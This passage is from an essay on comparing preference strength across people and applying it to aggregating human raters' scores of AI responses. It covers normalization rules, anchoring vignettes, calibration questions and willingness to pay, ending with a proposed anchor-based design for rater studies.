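| Cardinal, fully comparable | u_j becomes α + β·u_j | Gains, losses and levels |

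Suppose a model can give short or long answers. Ana's utilities are 6 for short and 5 for long, and Ben's are 2 and 5. Long answers have the higher total, 10 to 8. Adding 4 to both of Ben's numbers adds 4 to both totals, so long answers still win. But multiplying Ana's numbers by 4 makes the totals 26 for short and 25 for long, so short answers win. Comparing totals therefore requires Ana's and Ben's utilities to share a unit, but not a zero point.

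A rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparing people's levels of utility. It picks long answers, because the lower of the two utilities is then 5 instead of 2. If we add 4 to both of Ben's numbers, the lower utility is 6 with short answers and 5 with long ones, so the rule switches to short. The economist John Harsanyi draws the same distinction in his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). Utilitarians add up utilities, so they need to compare people's gains and losses, while the philosopher John Rawls's rule of favouring the worst off requires comparing levels.

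Averaging raw scores is like adding utilities. As with utilities, individual offsets don't affect the ranking if every rater scores every response. But the average score is guaranteed to rank responses by average evaluation only if evaluations have a common unit and all raters have the same slope. Averaging therefore already compares strength of preference between people, because it treats one point from Ana as equal to one point from Ben. Z-scoring also makes this comparison, but it treats one standard deviation of Ana's scores as equal to one standard deviation of Ben's.

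Giving everyone the same printed scale doesn't create a common unit. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines an aligned AI agent as one that maximizes a combination of people's utilities over time. It assumes that everyone reports utilities between the same minimum and maximum, but notes that this doesn't make the reports comparable. Which ways of combining utilities make sense depends on what can be compared between people. The framework allows the geometric mean, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 4 then raises every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But adding a constant to that person's utilities can change the ranking, so the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero for each person, which a 1–7 scale doesn't provide.

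### Why measuring each person separately is not enough

We can compare the strength of one person's preferences by offering her gambles. Suppose we offer Dana a choice between her middle response, R, and a coin toss that gives her either her favourite, P, or her least favourite, Q. If she takes the coin toss, the step from R up to P is larger for her than the step from Q up to R. With enough gambles, we could work out the relative sizes of all the steps in Dana's ranking. Harsanyi relies on utilities of this kind, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced.

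The gambles don't show how Dana's gaps compare with Ana's. Multiplying all of Dana's utilities by ten would predict exactly the same choices. Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the overall ranking of outcomes can be written as a sum of individuals' utilities. But as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, this holds only if one picks the right utility function for each person from the many that fit their preferences. With a different selection, the sum will generally give a different ranking. (Critics including Sen also doubt that gambles measure well-being at all. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word had no precise enough meaning for the two to come apart.)

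Knowing the relative sizes of each person's gaps doesn't help with a problem about collective choice either. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He wanted a rule to work for any set of rankings, and to rank one option above another whenever everyone does. He also wanted the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two, and he didn't want any single person to always get their way. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions.

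Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we replace rankings with cardinal utilities that aren't comparable between people. Suppose Dana's utilities for options P and Q are 7 and 1. If the group's ranking of P and Q can depend only on utilities for P and Q, those two numbers are all the rule can use from Dana. But dividing them by 6 and adding 3⅚ turns them into 5 and 4, and because utilities aren't comparable between people, the rule must treat both pairs the same way. Rescaling and shifting can turn any pair of numbers into any other pair in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the order of Dana's utilities, so Arrow's result still applies.

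Someone who wants to use strength of preference has two options. One is to find a real basis for comparing people. The economist Kevin Roberts, in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006), describes this as the usual way to avoid Arrow's theorem, but he argues that the available rules must still ignore various distributional issues even when both levels and gains are comparable. The other is to let responses besides P and Q affect how the group ranks P and Q. Normalization does this because it sets each rater's unit from all of that rater's scores.

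### The zero-one rule

The oldest of these rules applies range scaling to utilities. Economists call it the zero-one rule because it assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that people who equate well-being with preference satisfaction have to accept the zero-one rule. On their view, a person is well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer, and a utility is just a position in that person's ranking. If the ranking has no top or bottom, there is an infinite distance above and below every position, so no position in Ana's ranking is higher than one in Ben's. If it has a top and a bottom, and the distances between positions are meaningful, someone at the bottom has none of their preferences satisfied and someone at the top has all of them satisfied. Ana's bottom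 cannot be lower than Ben's, because she cannot have less than no preference satisfaction. The bottoms are therefore equal, as are the tops, and the rule follows without any appeal to fairness.

Hausman doesn't recommend comparing people's well-being by giving everyone's preference scale the same top and bottom. Under that rule, people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their actual lives are further from the best they can imagine. He thinks this is implausible. Since he also thinks morality requires comparing people's well-being, he concludes that well-being isn't preference satisfaction.

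His argument also gives little support to range scaling. His ranking covers everything a person has ever conceived of, while a rater's lowest score in a batch covers only the responses in that batch. If Ben rates twenty summaries, the worst may be only mildly dull, far from the worst thing he can imagine.

### Equal variance as equal say

The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend a different rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They write mainly about how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against one another, but they believe their arguments also bear on comparing people. They propose that each theory or person should get "equal say", and that the best way to provide it is to equalize the variance of their utilities, which amounts to z-scoring.

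Hausman claims that the zero-one rule is the only candidate, but many other statistics could be equalized. Sen suggested setting the worst option to 0 and the sum of all options to 1, which equalizes the distance from the worst option to the average if everyone faces the same number of options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested equalizing the distance from the average to the best. Both meant to show that the choice between such rules is arbitrary. But the existence of other rules doesn't fully answer Hausman. Under equal variance, one person's best option can score higher than another's, and Hausman would ask what the first person has more of once both have everything they want.

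Mirror-image preferences count against Sen's and Sepielli's suggestions. Suppose one person values nine options at 10 and one at 0, while another values nine at 0 and one at 10. Their opinions are equally lopsided, in opposite directions. The first person's average is 9 points above their minimum, and the second's is 1 point above. Sen's rule makes these distances equal, so it gives the second person's ten-point gap nine times the weight of the first's. Sepielli's rule instead gives the first person's gap nine times the weight of the second's.

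The zero-one rule treats mirror images alike but has trouble with preferences that fall into two clusters. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. The zero-one rule makes one lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so by this rule she should tell the truth, even if she were only 0.000001% confident in the second theory. Equalizing the variance reduces this effect, because a theory under which almost everything falls at one of two extremes has a large variance relative to its range.

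MacAskill and colleagues then offer two proofs that equal variance gives equal say. The first treats a person's utilities for *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options sits on the line where every coordinate is the same, and has no influence on the choice. The proof measures a person's say by the distance from their point to the nearest point on that line, which is the point where every coordinate equals the person's average, m:

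distance = √((u_1 − m)² + … + (u_n − m)²)

This distance is the standard deviation multiplied by √n, so equalizing it across raters also equalizes their variances. By this measure too, Dana's raw scores give her three times the influence of any other rater.

The proof assumes that every option gets equal weight and that straight-line distance is the right measure. If we instead measure distance by adding up the differences in each coordinate, equal say means equalizing the average distance from the median. If we use only the largest difference, equal say means equalizing the range, which is the zero-one rule. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance partly because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit it isn't obviously correct.

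The second proof uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose we don't know what other people's opinions will be, and we give one person a tiny amount of extra weight. The chance that this reverses the group's ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between that person's utilities for them. If voting power is just the chance of changing the result, giving everyone an equal say means equalizing the average gap between pairs of options. But a change also matters more to the person when the gap is large. If we define voting power as the chance of a change multiplied by its value to the person, it is proportional to the square of the gap, and its average over all pairs is proportional to the variance of the person's utilities. MacAskill and colleagues think this second definition is more natural.

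The second proof also assumes that, before we know anyone's opinions, swapping the labels on the options makes no difference to what we expect the group to think of them, and that whether one option is available is independent of which others are. It needs technical conditions to ensure that the probabilities change smoothly, and the person's gain must be measured in the same normalized units that decide the choice.

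The assumption about labels doesn't fit ratings of AI responses very well. Most raters agree that a garbled answer is bad, so one rater's low score for it rarely changes the outcome. But that score increases the rater's standard deviation, so z-scoring shrinks the gaps between their other scores, including those for responses that have a real chance of winning. As a result, two raters with equal variance can have very unequal influence on close decisions.

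### Three difficult cases

Suppose a rater gives nineteen responses a 4 and one response a 5 because she finds them almost equally good. Her standard deviation is about 0.22, so z-scoring turns her one-point gap into about 4.6 units. Another rater gives ten responses a 1 and ten a 7, and his six-point gap becomes 2 units. Her slight preference now counts more than twice as much as his strong one. The zero-one rule has a milder effect here, counting the two gaps equally.

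If she had given all twenty a 4, she would have had no influence, so even the slightest preference raises a rater's influence from none to a full share.

Z-scoring can let one person's mild preference outweigh another's extreme one. Suppose Eva and Finn rate five answers about a drug, and Eva knows that the first would be dangerous for her. She rates them −100, 1, 2, 3 and 4, while Finn rates them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Her standard deviation is about 41 and his is about 1.4. After z-scoring, Eva prefers the fifth answer to the dangerous one by about 2.5 units, and Finn prefers the dangerous one by about 2.8. The dangerous answer therefore has a higher total than Eva's favourite, although the second answer has the highest total of all. Under the zero-one rule, the dangerous answer and Eva's favourite tie.

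Making the danger ten times worse would leave Eva's gap at about 2.5 units. She also has almost no say over the four harmless answers, because a one-unit gap between two of them becomes about 0.02 units for her and 0.7 for Finn. MacAskill and colleagues describe equal say as a fixed amount of credit, and nearly all of Eva's goes to avoiding one answer.

In other cases, this limit makes the rule attractive. Philosophers have long worried about a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they always outweigh everyone else's interests. MacAskill and colleagues raise a similar worry about moral theories, using the example of someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that no lie is justified unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the numbers count at face value, that small chance is enough to rule out lying even to save billions of people. A rule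 that stops such a theory from dominating the decision also stops Eva's danger from counting fully, because both appear in the calculation as one enormous gap.

Suppose Ana and Ben score responses X, Y and Z, and the developer then adds a fourth response, W. Neither of them changes their mind about the first three.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben's score | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
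| Zero-one total, without W | 1.33 | **1.50** | 0.00 | |
| Zero-one total, with W | **1.60** | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Z-score total, without W | 0.96 | **1.34** | −2.29 | |
| Z-score total, with W | **1.80** | 1.56 | −1.46 | −1.89 |

Ana prefers X to Y by two points and Ben prefers Y to X by two points, so raw scores give a tie whether or not W is included. Without W, Ben's scores have a range of 3 and Ana's have a range of 4. Under the zero-one rule, his two points count as 0.67 and hers as 0.50, so Y wins. With W included, Ben's very low score for it extends his range to 5, so his two points count as 0.40 while hers still count as 0.50, and X wins. Adding W causes the same reversal under z-scoring, even though W comes last under both rules.

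Using other responses to set the unit has this drawback. It also lets whoever chooses what raters see influence the result, since a developer who wanted X to win could add a response that only Ben hates.

Normalizing separately for each choice can even make a group's preferences circular. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with moral theories that also applies to ten raters. Four prefer C to B and B to A, three prefer A to C and C to B, and three prefer B to A and A to C. When there are only two options, every rule of this kind gives each rater's preferred option the same advantage, so the majority wins. B beats A and C beats B, both by seven to three, but A beats C by six to four.

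MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer "broad normalization", which fixes each person's unit once, using all the choices they might face and weighting each by how likely it was before any evidence came in. If the ten raters' gaps between neighbouring options are all equal, putting A, B and C on one scale gives totals of 9, 10 and 11, and the circle disappears. Broad normalization would also help with the rater who gave nineteen 4s, provided she has stronger opinions about other things. Her standard deviation across all the choices she might face would then be larger, so her one-point gap would count for less.

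The broad version is hard to use because it requires knowing what someone thinks of every option they might face. MacAskill and colleagues accept this because they want to say what the right choice is, whether or not anyone can easily find it. A developer can approximate the broad version by standardizing over everything a rater has scored instead of over one batch. But if one rater has seen only medical questions and another only requests for poems, their scores still reflect different sets of options. Even with perfect information, standardizing gives someone who cares little about anything the same say as everyone else.

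### Measuring strength or sharing influence

People defend normalization in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is that it measures strength of preference correctly, so that a standard deviation of Ana's scores represents as much caring as a standard deviation of Ben's. The other is that it gives Ana and Ben equal influence, whether or not they care equally. MacAskill and colleagues take no position on which aim normalization should have. They add that even if there is no fact about who cares more, normalization might also put people on a common scale for the sake of an equitable agreement.

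The first defence holds only if everyone's evaluations of the responses have the same spread. That may be roughly true when the raters are similar and the responses are varied, since there is little reason to expect one rater to care much more than another. This assumption is hard to believe for Eva or for the rater who gave nineteen 4s. It also fails when the responses affect some people much more than others, which is when a developer would most want to know how strong people's preferences are.

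Robbins would reject the first defence because, on his view, there is no scientific fact about whose preference is stronger, and so nothing for normalization to recover. But his argument also counts against the objection. If comparisons between people are only conventions, we can't say that z-scoring misrepresents Eva's preferences, only that we would prefer a different convention.

Harsanyi thought that comparisons can be true or false. He imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. To answer, he would have to compare the friends' gains, and people manage this kind of thing all the time. His theory of how they do it starts from the idea that differences in what people enjoy have causes, such as their genes, education and experience. If R_i lists all the relevant facts about person *i*, then *i*'s utility in situation A is

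U_i(A) = V(A, R_i)

where V represents psychological laws that are the same for everyone. To compare two friends, we put each friend's characteristics into the same function. Fontaine (2010), in *The homeless observer*, describes Harsanyi's early work as centred on empathetic understanding, and empathy is the everyday version of this calculation, in which we imagine being the other person with their tastes and history.

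Harsanyi admitted that we know little about V and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. But he insisted that a judgement can be meaningful even if it is easy to get wrong. He thought the hardest cases involve cultural tastes. If some people say they greatly enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art that we don't enjoy, we may be unable to tell whether they really do or are deceiving themselves. This suggests that some comparisons between raters are much easier than others. Most people can imagine why a dangerous medical answer matters more to Eva than to Finn, but it is much less clear whether Ben dislikes flat prose more than Ana enjoys it.

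Hausman replies that the psychological laws we have are of the wrong kind. They can explain how someone's upbringing leads them to prefer Mozart to football, but not how the satisfaction of one person's preference compares with the satisfaction of another's on a common measure. If well-being is just preference satisfaction, he sees no evidence that could establish laws of that second kind. This is a serious problem for that view of well-being, but much less of one for the view that well-being consists partly in feelings such as pain and relief, which have recognizable causes and effects in everyone.

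People can also imagine being someone else only up to a point. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* objects that an observer couldn't acquire some of a person's characteristics without becoming a different person. It proposes that observers use sympathy, meaning care and concern for someone, instead of fully identifying with them. Observers may then reach different conclusions, and comparisons have to emerge from many of them. Gandjour argues that newer models of this kind share a defect with Harsanyi's and still can't compare the strength of people's preferences.

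Many decisions don't need precise comparisons, however. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, contrasts Zara, who is comfortable, healthy and safe, with Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp. It is fairly uncontroversial that Zara is better off, even if nobody could rank two people in similar circumstances. Pivato shows mathematically that rough comparisons like this can rule out many options that would otherwise remain open. In Dana's case, too, the choice between responses depended only on whether she cares more than one and a half times as much as each of the others. If she has to live with the illness and they are only curious about it, we can be fairly confident that she does, even if we don't know whether she cares three times as much or thirty times as much.

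The second defence avoids these difficulties because giving raters equal influence doesn't require assuming that they care equally. Similarly, the argument for giving everyone one vote doesn't depend on all voters caring equally about the result. Equal influence also discourages exaggeration. When a developer averages raw scores, a rater can gain influence by giving 1s and 7s. When each rater has a fixed amount of influence, exaggerating the difference between two responses leaves less influence for other comparisons.

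Equal say is in some ways a better principle for people than for the moral theories that MacAskill and colleagues mainly discuss. They report the objection that one can't be unfair to a theory, so a theory on which a decision is unimportant should have little influence over it. That objection doesn't apply to Finn, because a person can be treated unfairly. But fairness doesn't always require equal influence. If an answer is dangerous for Eva and only dull for Finn, many people would think it fair to give her more say.

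Raters also differ from voters because developers usually hire them to help predict what other people will want or need. If fourteen out of fifteen raters are healthy, giving each rater equal influence gives healthy users nearly all of it, even if most of the people who ask the question are ill. There is also no single neutral way to divide influence equally, because the zero-one rule, equal variance and the other rules in the two proofs each define influence differently.

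A developer who normalizes to give raters equal influence doesn't need to know how much Dana cares. But the resulting averages show what the raters would choose with equal influence, not which response matters most to them. A developer who thinks Dana's illness should give her more weight needs evidence from outside her scores.

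## Evidence from outside the ratings

Ben's scores could reflect either a dislike of the summaries or a habit of giving low numbers. An anchor, which is an item that should get the same evaluation from every rater, can distinguish between these explanations. If two raters score an anchor differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale.

Suppose Ben scores the summaries two points lower than Ana does, and both also score two anchors, which are items they see the same way. Ana gives the anchors a 3 and a 6. If Ben gives them a 1 and a 4, the gap on the summaries comes from his habit of scoring low. If he also gives them a 3 and a 6, the gap reflects his opinion of the summaries. If he gives them a 2 and a 5, one point of the gap is habit and the other is opinion.

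Two anchors are enough to find both a rater's offset and slope. Write w_1 and w_2 for the evaluations of the anchors that everyone shares, and z_1j and z_2j for rater j's scores. Ignoring noise,

b_j = (z_2j − z_1j) / (w_2 − w_1)

a_j = z_1j − b_j·w_1

and the evaluation behind any other score is (y_ij − a_j) / b_j. Take someone who scores three responses 3, 4 and 5, which could reflect either mild opinions or strong ones. If she gives a 3 to an anchor worth 1 and a 5 to an anchor worth 7, her slope is one third and her offset is 2⅔. Her three scores then stand for evaluations of 1, 4 and 7, so her opinions are strong and she reports them cautiously.

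The calculation is easy, but finding items that people really evaluate alike is hard. Political scientists tried using election candidates, because a candidate's position on an issue is the same whichever voter rates it. But voters will see that position differently if the candidate manages to seem to agree with all of them.

### Stories as anchors

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, used short stories about imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes, to address a problem that Amartya Sen had described in Indian health surveys. People in Kerala live longer than people elsewhere in India but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical facilities poor, report some of the least. Taking these answers at face value would mean sending doctors to Kerala when Bihar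 needs them more.

Respondents rate themselves and the vignette characters on the same scale. In one survey, King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). The five characters all lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win. Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. The other three fall in between.

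The 2002 survey covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers considered free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say, by 0.67 standard deviations in a standard statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and education.

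The simplest adjustment replaces each person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the characters. A self-rating below Moses becomes a 1, one level with Moses a 2, one between Moses and the next character a 3, and so on up to 11 for one above Alison. This reversed the result. About 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses, although he has no vote and no hope of being heard. A more elaborate model, which used the vignettes to estimate where each person switches from one answer to the next, put the Chinese respondents 0.36 standard deviations below the Mexicans. The Chinese respondents had reported more say because they needed much less of it before they stopped answering "no say at all".

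King and colleagues had no independent measure of political influence, so their confidence in the adjusted result comes from what they knew about the two countries. Their eyesight study is a better test. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across a road, and tested a random half of them with an eye chart. The two countries' answers were almost the same, but the eye chart showed that the Chinese respondents had considerably worse sight. Adjusting the answers with vignettes also gave the Chinese respondents worse sight, by 0.46 standard deviations.

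This kind of adjustment removes differences in people's standards as well as in their habits of writing high or low numbers. That makes sense for eyesight, because a person's idea of good eyesight doesn't affect how well they see. It makes less sense for Ben if he holds summaries to a strict standard that he would defend. If anchors showed that he sees the same merits in a summary as Ana does, the adjustment would raise his score to match hers, even if he thinks the summary isn't good enough to print.

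### When people read the stories differently

Vignettes work only under two assumptions. **Response consistency** means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. It fails if someone who feels inferior to the characters holds herself to a higher standard than them for having "a lot of say". **Vignette equivalence** means that everyone sees the same situation in a vignette, apart from random error. It would have failed for a health vignette that King and colleagues considered, which described a healthy person as someone who could run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, so they would have rated the runner as less healthy than someone who could manage only 5 km.

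*Slipping anchor?* (2011) tested vignette equivalence and response consistency on older people in England, and both failed. Vignette equivalence implies that different kinds of people see the same distance between any two vignettes, and they didn't. To test response consistency, the study used objective measures of health to work out how people used the scale for themselves, then compared this with how they used it for the characters in the vignettes. The two didn't match for either cognitive or physical functioning. The working-paper version also reports a weaker test that needs fewer assumptions, which response consistency passed for cognitive functioning. So the evidence against vignette equivalence is firmer than the evidence against response consistency, at least for these health questions.

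*Anchoring vignettes for health comparisons* used in-depth interviews to find out how people had reached their ratings. Response consistency, the assumption that people rate themselves and the vignette characters by the same standard, seemed to fail for some participants. It was more likely to hold if people imagined being in the character's state of health, or if the vignette described overall health instead of a single aspect of it.

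A short story also has to leave things out, and readers may fill the gaps from their own lives. If someone with a comfortable life imagines that the characters are comfortable too, she will rate them higher. The adjustment will then treat her as someone who tends to give high ratings, and lower her own well-being score.

### Circles as anchors

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using anchors that leave little room for interpretation. Their survey had 18 of these anchors, which they call calibration questions. Nine were visual and asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on the map of an invented continent. The other nine were vignettes on fairly narrow topics, such as the ability to remember things. The questions came in sets of three, with a low, a medium and a high example of the same property.

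The respondents, all in the United States, also answered 33 questions about their own well-being on the same 0–100 slider. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks.

The visual questions can separate scale use from opinion because a person's happiness shouldn't change how dark a circle looks. People's average answers to these questions had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average answers about their own lives, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The higher figure could mean that vignettes are better at detecting the habits people have when they rate their lives, or that people's own lives influence how they rate the vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues can't tell which, and explicitly telling people to rate other people's lives barely changed the correlations.

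Benjamin and colleagues estimated each person's shifter and stretcher, their versions of the offset and slope, by comparing the person's 18 answers with the sample's average answers. They measured the shifter at about 60 on the slider instead of at 0. A person one standard deviation above the mean on the shifter gave answers about 8 points higher. For 95% of people, the stretcher fell between 0.4 and 1.6, so one person could report a difference as 4 points and another could report the same difference as 16.

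In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three fifths of the variation in how they used the scale carried over from one topic to another, and the rest was specific to a topic. How someone rates circles therefore partly predicts how they rate other things.

The closer an anchor is to the topic researchers care about, the more likely people are to use the scale the same way for both, but the more likely they are to disagree about the anchor itself. Someone's rating of a circle has little to do with their opinions, but it may also have little to do with how they score summaries. Their rating of another summary depends more on their opinions and may better reflect how they score summaries.

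2,472 people answered the original 18 questions again, typically after seven weeks. About 89% of the variation in the stretcher (how widely a person spreads out their answers) had persisted, but only 55% of the variation in the shifter (how high their answers are overall). Because a person's shifter can change within weeks, subtracting one long-run average from their scores won't fully remove it, even if everyone has the same opinions.

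### What the adjustment changed

The adjustment made little difference to the results for life satisfaction. With or without it, people who were married, religious or better paid reported being more satisfied, and unemployed people reported being less satisfied. The adjustment did change several results for a question about not feeling anxious.

The difference depends on where the answers fall on the scale. When the average answer to a calibration question was near 70, most demographic groups gave similar answers, but when it was near 55, the groups diverged. The average for life satisfaction was near 70 and the average for anxiety was near 55. A developer who used only excellent responses as anchors could make the opposite mistake, seeing that raters agree at the top of the scale and missing the differences further down.

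Adjustment also cut the variance of reported well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error and one fifth from removing differences in scale use, so much of the apparent inequality in happiness may come from people moving a slider imprecisely.

As a check, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height on the slider and to give it in feet and inches. If everyone rated their height accurately and used the slider the same way, a standardized measure of the link between the two answers would be 1. It was 0.49 before the adjustment and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. This is good evidence that the method works, though the adjustment also removes random error, which accounts for some of the improvement.

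These results are for averages and relationships across thousands of people, and the method is much less reliable for correcting one person's answers. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, while the standard deviation of the estimates was only 0.38. Correcting a score means dividing by the stretcher, so an estimate close to zero can turn an ordinary answer into an absurd one. Benjamin and colleagues therefore avoid correcting individuals. A developer can't solve the problem by correcting whole groups either, because demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher.

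Two reviewers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, praised the work highly in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), but both had reservations. Prati's main concern was that a large survey might have room for only two or three calibration questions, and it is unclear how well the method would work with so few. Kaiser wanted a comparison with the standard statistical method for correcting scale use, and evidence from other countries and more traditional surveys. He also doubted that a single calibration question could be both neutral enough for everyone to see it the same way and close enough to well-being for people to use the scale as they do when rating their well-being.

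Kaiser thought the small effect on life satisfaction was the most important result because it suggests that differences in scale use may be less of a problem than researchers feared. That is encouraging for people who study happiness across populations, but less so for a developer with fifteen raters, because the raters' individual habits may not average out.

The public version of the paper dates from December 2023. In November 2025, The Unjournal reported that a revision was coming with data from a large representative American sample, and that Benjamin and colleagues would consider how few calibration questions the method needs. The Unjournal's 2026 workshop page still cites the 2023 version.

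### Money as a common unit

Anchors can show that Ana and Ben use numbers alike, but not how much each would give up to get the response they prefer. To measure that more directly, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better of two responses.

If Ana would pay $1 for a short answer and Ben would pay $10 for a long one, the payments favour long answers by $9. Neither has used a rating scale, so there is no offset or slope to correct. A dollar is also the same amount whoever offers it, unlike a point on a 1–7 scale.

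However, a dollar doesn't matter equally to everyone. Suppose Ana earns $20,000 a year and would pay $2 for a short answer, while Ben earns $200,000 and would pay $10 for a long one. Adding up the payments favours Ben. But if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, Ana's $2 means as much to her as $20 would to him, and her preference is twice as strong as his. Adding up dollars would give rich raters more influence even when they care less.

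The developer could divide each payment by the rater's income. But this assumes we know how much a dollar means to a poor person compared with a rich one, and Robbins denied that any evidence could settle that. So the correction needs the same kind of interpersonal comparison that money was supposed to provide. Another option is to divide by each person's standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do. If being rich raises all of someone's payments in the same proportion, this cancels the effect of wealth, but only by treating everyone as caring equally. Giving each rater the same budget to spend has a similar effect.

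Willingness to pay is most useful for comparing people with similar incomes. If Eva would pay $200 to avoid the drug answer that is dangerous for her, and Finn, who earns about the same, would pay $1 to get it, that is strong evidence that she cares more. Even then, either could exaggerate if they only have to state an amount and not pay it. And if Eva is poor, the most she can pay may be far less than her safety is worth to her. A healthy rater who judges answers for patients has no use for the answer herself, so her own willingness to pay is weak evidence of what patients need.

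### Values as a test of harm scores

King and colleagues could check their adjustment against an eye chart, and Benjamin and colleagues against a tape measure. No comparable measure exists for how harmful an insult is, but a developer can measure raters' values separately and see whether those values predict the harm scores.

If raters in one region give higher harm scores than raters in another, the two groups may differ in their values or in how they use numbers. A difference in values becomes the more likely explanation if raters who hold religion sacred give higher scores to a joke about prayer, both within each region and between regions. The evidence is stronger still if their scores are higher only on items related to religion. Suppose that, within one region, religious raters give the joke an average of 3.5 and other raters give it 2.5, but both groups give 2 to instructions for cheating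 at cards. If the religious raters simply tended to use higher numbers, they would have given the cheating instructions a higher score too.

The test can go wrong if the measure of values is itself a rating scale, because a habit of writing high numbers would then raise both the ratings and the measured values. Questionnaires often try to prevent this by reversing half the questions, so that a high number means a weak value. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this cancels the shifter only if people shift their answers equally on both kinds of question, and they know of no study that has tested this. Reversing questions also doesn't remove the effect of the stretcher.

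Asking raters about their behaviour avoids the rating scale, but their answers may still be correlated with how they use it. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, people who attended religious services more often had higher shifters. Other things being equal, those who went more than once a week had shifters about 3 points higher on the 100-point slider than those who never went. If religious raters give slightly higher harm scores to everything, scale use could fully explain those higher scores. But 3 points is too little to explain a gap of a quarter of the scale on one joke. A developer should therefore use anchors to estimate scale use first, then check whether raters' values predict the remaining differences.

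If a questionnaire about values predicts raters' harm scores, that is evidence that the differences in scores are genuine, but a failure to predict them is only weak evidence that they aren't. The questionnaire may have covered the wrong values, or a rater may find a comment harmful because of something that happened to her, which no general measure of values would detect.

### A design for AI raters

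No single source of evidence can settle what Ben's scores mean, but a developer could combine several. Suppose a developer wants to know how 100 raters use a 0–100 slider to score news summaries.

The raters would score two kinds of anchor, using the same slider and end labels. The neutral anchors would be circles and lines like those Benjamin and colleagues used. The text anchors would be short passages that differ in one obvious property. For example, raters could score how repetitive a paragraph is when it has one, three or six needless repetitions. The developer would need low, medium and high examples of both kinds, and would mix the text anchors in with the ordinary summaries so that raters don't treat them as a test.

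Adding anchors is less of a burden for paid raters than for survey respondents. A survey respondent may tolerate only a few extra questions, but a paid rater might score 1,000 summaries, so 72 anchors would increase the work by about 7%. If the errors are independent, 72 anchors would also halve the typical error that Benjamin and colleagues had with 18 questions.

*Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that survey answers were less consistent and less informative when respondents compared themselves directly with the person in a vignette instead of rating each separately. Showing raters a summary beside an anchor and asking which is better might have the same problem, though comparing two texts may be easier than comparing oneself with a stranger. The direct comparison might also seem simpler, so a developer could test it against separate ratings before choosing.

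Each rater would then score some of the same summaries and anchors again after several weeks. If Ben's scores for both have risen by 10 points, his offset has probably changed. If only his scores for the summaries have risen, he has probably changed his mind about them. The repeats would also show how much of his scoring is noise. Since raters' offsets are fairly unstable, the developer should include a few anchors in every batch instead of measuring each rater once.

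The developer would also have to check that raters treat anchors like ordinary summaries. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested a similar assumption in health surveys in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They asked people to describe and rate their own health, and later showed them vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. People who use the scale consistently should give the vignette the same rating they gave themselves. Similarly, a developer could take a summary that a rater had scored as an ordinary one, reword it slightly, and present it openly as a test item. If the rater scores it much more harshly the second time, the anchors are measuring how people behave in tests.

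The pattern of scores would then suggest an explanation for a rater who scores summaries lower than other people do.

| Circles and lines | Text anchors | Summaries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A general habit of writing low numbers |
| Usual | Low | Low | A habit limited to texts, a stricter standard for writing, or a dislike of this kind of writing |
| Usual | Usual | Low | A low opinion of these summaries |

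(For repetition, "low" means that the rater is harsher, since a high number there is a criticism.)

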